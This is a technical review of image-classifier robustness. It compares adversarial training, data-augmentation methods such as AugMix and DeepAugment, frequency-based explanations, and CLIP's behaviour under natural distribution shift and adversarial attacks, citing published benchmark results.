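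Sketches are harder to explain on this view, because they have even less of the original texture than paintings, so the gain should be larger, yet it is much smaller. The network trained at 2/255 and the contrastively trained one with nearly the same clean accuracy differ by 7.6 points on ImageNet-R but only 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch (23.1% against 20.5%). However, Taori and colleagues found substantial gains on both sets for the networks with noise-filtering layers, so the size of the gain on sketches seems to depend on the network.

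Shape bias isn't necessary for doing well on renditions either. One network trained with a modern recipe has a shape bias of 0.19, slightly below the ordinary network's, but scores 43.0% on ImageNet-R, more than any of the adversarially trained networks. Its higher clean accuracy, 79.2%, may explain part of this.

A network can also acquire a shape bias without becoming harder to attack. Gavrikov and Keuper include a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs repainted by an algorithm in random artistic styles, which destroys the link between texture and label. It has a shape bias of 0.81 and an accuracy of 60.2% on clean photographs and 40.2% on ImageNet-R. The network adversarially trained at 4/255 has similar accuracies, 63.9% and 38.9%. But under a mild PGD attack, the network trained on repainted photographs keeps only 12.3% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary network and 61.2%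 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may therefore help with renditions because it changes which features a network uses, and other methods can produce the same change without protecting against attack.

### Corruptions and the size of the budget

Several teams tested published robust models on corrupted images and concluded that adversarial training either does not help or does harm. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that these models had been trained with too large a perturbation budget. The models' developers had chosen the budget to resist attacks, and nobody had adjusted it for corruptions.

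To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100 (every tenth ImageNet class) and tried a range of attack budgets. They mostly trained with single-gradient-step attacks, which are sufficient at small budgets and only double the computation needed for training. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 74.6%. Adversarial training gave 82.7% with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. The smaller budget lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, from 95.1% to 93.3%, so both ρ and τ should be clearly positive. An L2 budget of 0.1 did slightly better, with 93.6% on clean images and 83.4% on corrupted ones.

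They had picked the best budget using the same corruptions they reported results on, which could inflate those results. When they picked again using four other corruptions, they got the same budgets on CIFAR-10.

The averages conceal large differences between corruptions. These are accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10-C for different L2 budgets:

| Budget | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast | All 15 |
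|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 47.1 | 56.6 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 73.7 |

In most of the columns, a larger budget has two opposing effects. It makes the network less sensitive to the corruption, but it also lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted pictures falls with it. The best budget is about 0.1 on average, 0.05 to 0.08 for frost, and 0.5 for a kind of noise that replaces single pixels. On fog and contrast, even the smallest budget lowers accuracy, so tuning the budget cannot make adversarial training help.

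A budget of 0.1 helps even though most of these corruptions change a picture by an L2 length of between 1 and 10. The half-space formula of Ford and colleagues may explain why. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, a picture whose nearest error is 0.1 away has an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. Moving that error out to 0.2 lowers the rate to Φ(−2), or 2.3%, although the noise has a length of 5.5. Kireev and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with other corruptions, but note that these are more complicated because they are not Gaussian noise.

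They also explain why adversarial training can do better than training on noise, which seems the more direct approach. Noise with σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 picture nearly always has a length close to 2.8. A network trained only on noisy pictures learns to classify correctly at that distance from the original and may do worse closer in. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise level used in training. Adversarial training avoids this problem because an attack can stop anywhere within its budget. Using noisy pictures for only half of each batch largely removed the problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, above that of adversarial training. However, this comparison favours training on noise, because noise is one of the corruptions in the test.

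Much of the benefit disappeared on larger images. On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, the best L-infinity budget raised accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best L2 budget raised it to 48.4%. Results were similar for the 48 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, where ordinary training gave 41.1% accuracy, the best adversarially trained network reached 42.1%, and the one trained at 8/255 reached only 28.8%. Mouton and colleagues found far larger gains on medical images in 2026, so the type of image matters as well as its size.

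Adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues had tuned for corruptions did not improve accuracy on renditions. On the ImageNet-R pictures from their 100 classes, accuracy was 33.2% with ordinary training and with both kinds of adversarial training. This is consistent with the gains in the 48-model study, because Kireev and colleagues used a budget that barely reduced clean accuracy, and such a budget is probably too small to make a network rely on shape instead of texture. The best budget for one shift can therefore be useless for another.

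### Fine and coarse detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed a frequency-based explanation for the split between noise and fog. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are wide and carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves are narrow and carry the fine detail. Natural pictures have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, so it mainly disturbs the fine detail, where natural pictures have little energy. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad areas.

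For a corruption C that turns a picture X into C(X), Yin and colleagues measured the share of the change that is high-frequency:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy more on corruptions with a larger share of their content in high frequencies. Both methods reduced accuracy on corruptions where that share was low.

Yin and colleagues also tested the networks' sensitivity to individual frequencies by adding a single wave pattern at a time to test pictures and counting the errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When noise was restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. They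 concluded that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on coarse structure, which fog and low contrast damage.

If this is right, a network that never sees fine detail should show the same pattern without any adversarial training. They trained one network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from its input, and another behind a high-pass filter, which removes the lowest. Accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C was:

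| Pictures | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

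The low-pass filter helped and hurt on the same corruptions as adversarial training, and did better on average. This is good evidence for the frequency account of corruptions. It also suggests that a network can get most of this benefit without resisting attacks, because Yin and colleagues argue that filtering out fine detail does not stop an attacker. The ordinary network was not robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker limited to coarse changes should still find errors easily. When Yin and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network, the successful changes were mostly low-frequency.

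Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength at each frequency as simulated fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy on the fog itself fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest setting and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. Two changes with the same frequencies can evidently pose quite different problems for a network. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because images carry most of their information at low frequencies.

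The 48-model study raises another doubt, because accuracy on low-pass pictures across all its networks had no meaningful correlation with most tests other than the attack. Networks that could make some use of fine detail alone tended to do better on every test except the attack, though even the best recognised only 9% of pictures on average from their high frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a model's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on its dataset, training method and architecture.

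Still, the account could extend to video. If an object moves by d pixels between two frames, a wave of length L pixels in the image changes by up to 2·sin(πd/L) times its amplitude. For a movement of one pixel, that is 6% for a wave 100 pixels long and 141% for a wave 4 pixels long. Small movements therefore change fine detail much more than coarse structure, which would favour a network that ignores fine detail. Taori and colleagues' correlations fit this. Models with high effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust also tended to have more of it on JPEG compression (0.80), but less on fog (about −0.6) and contrast (−0.61). Real frames also differ in blur, lighting and viewpoint, so the calculation covers only part of the change.

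### How the claim could fail

These results suggest that adversarial training raises effective robustness when a shift mostly alters fine detail and leaves the object's coarse structure intact, which is a narrower claim than the single-cause view. It helps little when objects appear in new positions or settings, as in ObjectNet, and it hurts when the shift weakens the coarse structure, as fog does. Whether it also raises τ depends on the perturbation budget, because a large budget reduces clean accuracy too much.

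The benefit of adversarial training does not depend on how much a shift changes the pixels or how slight it looks to people. Adversarial training helps against noise whose norm is far larger than the training budget. It barely helps on ImageNetV2, which is the mildest of the natural shifts but consists of new photographs with their own shapes and layouts.

This kind of claim is easy to protect from contrary results by deciding afterwards which shifts count as fine detail. Corruptions can be classified in advance by their high-frequency share, but measuring that share requires the same picture before and after the change. Among the natural shifts, only the video frames come in such pairs. Calling renditions "mostly fine detail" is a judgement about how paintings and toys look. Sketches seem to fit that description at least as well, so the small gain on them for ResNet-50s counts somewhat against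 the claim.

This view would be clearly refuted if adversarially trained models had no effective robustness to a shift that changes only fine detail, such as photographing the same scenes with a different camera or saving the images in a different file format. It would also be refuted if they consistently outperformed ordinary models of equal clean accuracy on new viewpoints. The explanation that ignoring fine detail helps can be tested separately by running the low-pass network on the video frames and ImageNet-R. If the explanation is right, that network should have a positive ρ on both, even though it was never adversarially trained.

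## Does training against image corruptions protect against attack

Adversarial training improves accuracy on some corruptions, so training for corruptions might also make a network harder to attack. Ford and colleagues found a moderate effect of this kind when they trained on Gaussian noise. The most successful methods against corruptions use more varied data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images but keeps their labels. If corruptions and attacks cause errors through the same weakness, a network that has learned to handle blur, snow and JPEG compression should also resist attacks better.

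### Three ways to vary the training pictures

Networks trained on one corruption tend to memorise it and do no better on others. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to avoid this by making the training pictures as varied as possible while keeping them recognisable. AugMix alters a picture x in four steps:

1. Pick between one and three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another. This is a chain.
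2. Run three such chains, each starting from the original picture.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original, using a random weight m between 0 and 1.

In symbols,

x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·[ w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x) ]

A long chain of operations can quickly ruin an image, but blending keeps the result close to the original. The training operations exclude any that resemble an ImageNet-C corruption, including noise, blur and changes in contrast or brightness, so the test corruptions are new to the network.

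AugMix also changes the loss. The network processes the original picture and two altered versions, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. With M for their average, the loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ · [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the second term, the consistency loss. This loss is zero if the three predictions agree. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on two versions and 0.3 on the third, with "cat" as the only alternative, the sum in brackets is 0.57 and the loss is a third of that, 0.19. Training therefore pushes the network to give the same answer for all three versions.

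Each part of AugMix lowers the error rate on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet had an error rate of 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with single random chains, 13.1% with blended chains, and 11.2% when the consistency loss was added. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet had an error rate of 26.2%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 (AlexNet scores 100). Accuracy on clean images rose by 1.5 points.

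DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, distorts training pictures using two existing image-to-image networks, one built to compress pictures and the other to increase their resolution. As a picture passes through a network, the program randomly zeroes, negates or otherwise scrambles some of the network's weights and internal signals. The resulting picture still shows the same object, but with odd colours and textures. The classifier then trains on the clean dataset and two distorted copies, one from each network.

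AugMix and DeepAugment each bring about half the gain on ImageNet-R that they achieve together. Accuracy was 36.1% with ordinary training, 41.1% with AugMix and 42.2% with DeepAugment. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images gave only 37.2%, and adversarial training at 4/255 gave 31.4%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. But when classifiers trained on photographs of North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, the error rate was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment.

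*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method that blends training pictures with highly structured images that belong to no class. These images are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate one part of a network. The method adds or multiplies each training picture with one of these images, or with an altered copy of the picture, up to four times in a row.

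### Results under a very mild attack

The 48 ResNet-50s in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* include networks trained with all three methods. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | PGD attack, L-infinity 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 31.0 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 54.4 | 32.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
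| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4 | 51.9 | 22.3 |
| NoisyMix | 77.1 | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| PyTorch's newer general recipe | 80.3 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.03 | 75.8 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 1/255 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on corrupted images by 18 points and accuracy under attack by 22 points, which looks like good evidence for a common cause. But adversarial training at 1/255 protected much better against the attack, with 66.4% accuracy, and did slightly worse than ordinary training on corruptions.

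The attack is far too mild to show real protection, though. It can change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Each step of the attack is 2/255, four times the largest change allowed, so nearly every pixel value ends up at the top or bottom of its allowed range and the attack can't make fine adjustments.

The 40% also looks less impressive next to other rows of the table, because a network can reach it on this test with hardly any training against attack. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.03 gives the same protection as the two augmentations together, though that budget, spread evenly, would change each pixel value by only a fiftieth of a step. PyTorch's recipe comes within half a point of the same result.

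The gain on corruptions also does not reliably predict the gain under attack. AugMix, PixMix and NoisyMix all reach between 50% and 55% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but their accuracies under attack range from 22% to 51%. NoisyMix, the most accurate under attack, is the only one of the three that adds noise to its training images. That fits Ford and colleagues' original argument, which was about Gaussian noise, better than it fits a general link between corruptions and attacks.

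### Larger budgets and better attacks

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, tested the same augmentations much more severely, combining two strong attacks, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, on CIFAR-10. They also proposed AdversarialAugment, which turns DeepAugment into a form of adversarial training. It searches for the small change to the image-to-image network's weights that maximizes the classifier's loss, whereas DeepAugment scrambles the network at random.

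Let c be the image-to-image network, φ its weights and δ the change to them. The aim is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) from D of { max over permitted δ of L(θ, c_{φ+δ}(x), y) }

This has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the weights of a network that redraws the picture instead of the pixels themselves. In every layer, the change δ can have a Euclidean length of at most a fixed fraction ν of the length of that layer's weights. For EDSR, the resolution-increasing network that DeepAugment also uses, a ν of 1.5% was enough to produce varied pictures without destroying their content. An additional check limits the distortion if a picture has changed too much.

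Accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | L-infinity 1/255 | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 70.6 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 87.7 | 42.3 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepAugment | 92.6 | 88.1 | 60.2 | 23.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.4 | 92.0 | 62.8 | 23.2 | 2.9 |
| AdversarialAugment (EDSR) | 93.4 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 41.1 | 9.3 |
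| AdversarialAugment and AugMix | 96.2 | 90.6 | 72.2 | 35.1 | 6.9 |
| All three | 94.9 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 67.1 |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together raises accuracy from 17% to 63% against attacks of size 1/255. At 2/255, the augmented network's accuracy is only 23%, while the adversarially trained network's is almost 80%. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the augmented network is nearly always wrong. Yet it scores 9 points higher than the adversarially trained network on corrupted images, so choosing between the two by corruption score would mean picking the one that is much easier to attack.

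The gains on ImageNet are smaller still. Calian and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD, restarted ten times. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the mean corruption error from 82.4 to 70.1. Accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.5 went from 15.4% to 16.1%, and under an L-infinity attack of 1/255 from 0.2% to 0.4%. With AugMix alone, accuracy under the L2 attack fell to 13.2%. (The paper's text describes both augmentations as weak against L2 attacks and somewhat resistant to L-infinity ones, which fits the CIFAR-10 figures but not these.)

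The PGD tests in *PixMix* gave similar results. Under a 20-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.7% with ordinary training, 13.2% with AugMix and 17.9% with PixMix. The error rate on corrupted images was 26.4% with ordinary training, 12.4% with AugMix and 9.5% with PixMix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix without its consistency loss here to save memory, so the full method might do somewhat better. On ImageNet, every network they tested had zero accuracy at this attack budget.

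Some augmentations reduced errors on corrupted pictures but made networks easier to attack. Mixup, which averages pairs of training pictures and their labels, reduced errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 26.4% to 21.0%, but accuracy under attack fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a version of PixMix that used only black-and-white fractals from an existing collection cut corruption errors from 50.0% to 33.9%, but its accuracy under attack was 1.8%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary training. All these accuracies under attack are so low that the differences matter little in practice, but they show that a network can get better at classifying corrupted pictures without becoming harder to attack.

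### Searching for the worst corruption

AdversarialAugment gives considerably more protection than random augmentation, even though its attacker never changes pixels directly. Calian and colleagues suggest that small changes to the early layers of the image-to-image network act much like small changes to the image. If so, the method is partly ordinary adversarial training. Combining it with DeepAugment gave the best result on ImageNet, with 42.7% accuracy under the L2 attack of 0.5 and 12.8% under the L-infinity attack of 1/255, but only 1.2% at 2/255.

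Adding AugMix to AdversarialAugment usually reduced this protection on CIFAR-10. Calian and colleagues tried four image-to-image networks separately and all four together. AugMix improved accuracy on corrupted images in every case, but it also lowered accuracy under all four attacks in every case except the U-Net network. With the VQ-VAE network, for example, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.2% to 79.2%, while accuracy under the 2/255 attack fell from 18.4% to 5.7%. Results on ImageNet were mixed. With EDSR, AugMix raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 32.9% to 34.3%, but lowered it from 42.7% to 34.8% when training already included DeepAugment.

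The paper does not explain these losses. AugMix may let the network recover useful but fragile features. Clean accuracy rose along with corruption accuracy in all the CIFAR-10 cases, by more than 9 points with one network, and some of that improvement may depend on patterns that an attacker can reverse. However, AugMix made an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to attack, so its effect must depend on how the network is otherwise trained.

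*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) combines random variety with a worst-case search. It picks its operations at random, as AugMix does, but uses gradient steps to find the blending weights m and w that give the largest loss. Because the resulting pictures are so varied, the network uses separate normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, for clean and altered pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, the largest network's accuracy rose from 89.1% with AugMix to 92.1% with AugMax. On ImageNet-C, the gain over AugMix was only 0.4 points.

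The only attack in that study shifts and rotates the image, taking the worst of ten random tries. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 30.3% with ordinary training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. But AugMix and AugMax both train on shifts and rotations, so these results are little evidence of how AugMax would perform under an Lp attack, which the study did not test.

A harder search is not always better. When Wang and colleagues adversarially chose both the blending weights and the strengths of the operations, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures dropped to 38.7%, compared with 48.5% for ordinary training. Training on the worst case seems to help mainly with the kind of change that the search covers, and it can reduce accuracy on other kinds.

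### Newer augmentations

Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), and some newer work also reports results under attack. *MoireDB* (2025), which replaces PixMix's fractals with computer-generated interference patterns, tests against both corruptions and attacks. *S²-FracMix* (2026) compares six ways of mixing training images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Its own method was best on both tests, with 53.8% accuracy on corrupted images and 27.5% under attack. The next best, AdAutoMix, had 51.4% and 24.3%.

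These figures are weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness improve together, because the attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. A network can withstand one step and still fail against a search that takes many. Even under this easy test, the two did not always improve together. FMix was 4 points better than CutMix on corrupted pictures, but their accuracies under attack were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.8%. The AutoAttack results from 2021 are much better evidence, although they concern older augmentations.

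*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) starts from the premise that AugMix alone does not protect against adversarial examples. It describes a version of AugMix that replaces one of the two altered images in the consistency loss with an adversarial example, so the network trains against attacks as well as random changes.

### What the half-space formula predicts

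The poor results under attack are consistent with the single-cause view, because its half-space formula predicts them. Under that formula, if augmentation cuts the share of noisy copies that a network mislabels from 1% to 0.01%, the nearest error is only 1.6 times as far away as before.

For noise with σ = 0.1, the distances are:

| Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Distance to the nearest error |
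|---|---|
| 43% | 0.02 |
| 9% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.50 |

The first two shares match the average error rates that Calian and colleagues measured on the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, 43% with ordinary training and 9% with DeepAugment and AugMix together. For a picture with exactly these error rates, augmentation would increase the distance to the nearest error from 0.02 to 0.13. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.22, and 2/255 allows up to 0.43. We should expect some extra protection at the smallest budgets and almost none at an L2 budget of 0.5, which roughly matches the attack results.

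The view that the two properties are separate also predicts that training on corruptions gives little protection against attack, so the failure of these augmentations doesn't favor either view. The views differ on whether a network's errors in noise determine how far away its nearest errors are. If errors in noise do determine this distance, a network that makes fewer of them should be harder to attack.

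Two comparisons count against that. On Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C, PixMix makes 53% as many errors as AlexNet and AugMix makes 65%, yet AugMix has higher accuracy under the mild PGD attack (31.0% against 22.3%). On CIFAR-10, the network with L2 adversarial training has a higher error rate on noisy images than the one with DeepAugment and AugMix (13.9% against 8.8%), but its accuracy under the L2 attack is 67.1%, compared with 2.9% for the augmented network. The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested deviated from the formula in the same direction.

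However, these comparisons average over pictures, while the formula applies to a single picture. Two networks with the same average error can differ greatly on a typical picture. One might mislabel 1% of the noisy copies of nearly every picture, while the other might mislabel almost no copies of most pictures and nearly all copies of a few. Standard corruption benchmarks have too few noisy copies of each picture to distinguish these cases.

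Much of the noise in ImageNet-C is also too strong for the formula. If the error region is a half-space, at most half of the noisy copies of a correctly labelled picture can be errors. The ordinary ImageNet network that Calian and colleagues tested has a clean accuracy of 74.9%, so under this assumption its error rate in noise could not exceed 63%, even if it mislabelled every noisy copy of the pictures it got wrong when clean. Its measured error rate on the noise corruptions was 76%. Large gains at such strengths may therefore be very weak evidence about the boundary close to a clean picture.

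A fair test would repeat Ford and colleagues' image-by-image check on AugMix and PixMix networks, using a strong attack. If the nearest errors are about as far away as the formula predicts, these augmentations leave networks easy to attack because their error rate in mild noise, though low, is still too high. If the attack finds errors much closer than that, the decision boundary has a shape that accuracy in noise doesn't capture, which strengthens the case that adversarial robustness is separate even from robustness to noise.

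## Are image-text models that withstand natural shift easy to attack

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing whether defences against attacks or corruptions help with new photographs. The single-cause view also implies the reverse, that a model that copes well with new photographs should be harder to attack. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues compared, the few gains from extra data were too small to test this properly. Image-text models, which learn from pictures and their captions, allow a better test because they gain far more on natural shifts.

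### How CLIP learns and classifies

The best-known image-text model is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

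CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The two kinds of embedding have the same length, so the cosine of the angle between them can measure how well a picture and a text match. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 real pairs. There are about 1.07 billion ways to combine a picture and a text from the batch, and training raises the cosine for the real pairs and lowers it for all the others. For a picture xᵢ with text tᵢ, the loss is

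−ln { exp(s · cos(f(xᵢ), g(tᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(f(xᵢ), g(tⱼ))) }

where the sum runs over every text in the batch and s is a scale that the model learns, up to a limit of 100. At that limit, a text whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times its probability. A second loss does the same in the other direction, picking the right picture for each text, and CLIP trains on the average of the two.

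CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet pictures, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lion", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding. CLIP then assigns each picture to the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's own. Once the class embeddings are fixed, the result is an ordinary image classifier with a linear last layer, so PGD works on it just as it does on a ResNet.

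### Accuracy on shifted photographs

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had used. They measured each model's robustness gap, the difference between its accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on the shifted sets. The gap was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Most of this gain disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet by training a new last layer on the ImageNet training pictures, leaving the image encoder unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2 but fell on ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points), ObjectNet (3.8), the sketches (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). The encoder still had the features that had helped with paintings and odd viewpoints. The new layer may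 have given more weight to patterns that hold only in ImageNet, but the researchers say they don't know whether that is the reason.

A small part of CLIP's advantage comes from letting researchers choose the class names. ImageNet has no "person" class, so to test an ImageNet model on YouTube videos, researchers have to combine its outputs for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing new class names for each test set raised average effective robustness by 5%, with nearly all of the gain on a few sets.

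### The same models under attack

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested CLIP on the same seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and 11 attacks. They compared four CLIP models with standard classifiers of the same architecture, and also tested two larger CLIP models with no standard counterpart. The attacks on ImageNet used 1,000 randomly chosen validation images.

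The table shows some of the results. BIM (the basic iterative method) and DeepFool are white-box attacks. BIM takes repeated gradient steps, much like PGD, while DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary. NES is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, an architecture that splits a picture into small squares. Both accuracies under attack are for L-infinity changes of at most 8/255.

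| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | BIM accuracy (%) | BIM median distance | DeepFool median distance | NES accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 60.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-50x16, CLIP | 70.7 | 79.2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 49.0 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.2 | 50.9 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 75.5 |
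| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 77.8 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 42.8 |

The CLIP version of ViT-B/16 is 27 points better than the standard one on paintings and toys, although it is 17 points worse on ImageNet. Under BIM with a budget of 8/255, the CLIP version gets all 1,000 pictures wrong and the standard version gets only 7 right. We can tell almost nothing from these two accuracies about which model is easier to attack, because that budget is too large for any model without adversarial training to withstand.

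The median distances are more informative. For each picture, the attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the median is the size of change that is enough for half the pictures. It is 0.004 for the standard ViT-B/16, or about one of the 255 steps of a pixel value, and 0.001 for CLIP, about a quarter of a step. An attack on the standard model therefore needs a change roughly four times as large, a difference that doesn't appear in the accuracies at 8/255.

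The fourfold difference is approximate because the BIM distances are rounded to one significant digit, and all six CLIP models have the same value, 0.001. The DeepFool distances have more digits and show a difference in the same direction. Clean accuracy also affects the comparison if the median includes pictures that a model mislabels without any attack, which have a distance of zero. CLIP's median would then be the change that makes it mislabel only about a quarter of the pictures it otherwise gets right, compared with about 40% for the standard model.

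A fairer comparison is between the larger CLIP ResNet and the standard ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracies are only 5 points apart. The CLIP model is 44 points better on ImageNet-R and 23 points better on ObjectNet (58.9% against 35.8%), but DeepFool can fool it with a change a quarter as large. It also keeps less of its accuracy under the NES attack. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the benchmark against the prediction that models which withstand natural shift are harder to attack.

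Comparing the ResNet pairs also avoids a problem with the standard vision transformers, which is that they may have been pretrained on outside data. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison models as trained on ImageNet and mention no earlier training on other pictures. But the standard ViT-B/16 scores 50.6% on ImageNet-A, where the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.8%, and its developers had pretrained this architecture on 300 million pictures. The version in the benchmark may well have been pretrained in a similar way. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP beats the standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but in their results this holds only for the ResNets. The standard ViT-B/16 is slightly better than CLIP on ImageNet-A and on both video sets. If it was pretrained on outside data, comparing it with CLIP compares two kinds of pretraining, and the ResNet pairs are the better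 guide to what CLIP's training adds.

The standard models do not do better under every attack. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as the substitute model for four transfer attacks, and the CLIP ResNet-101 did better than the standard one under all four, with 54.8% against 44.5% in one case. This is probably because the standard ResNet-101 is more similar to the substitute, so the same changes fool both. The transfer results are therefore little evidence of how close CLIP's nearest errors are.

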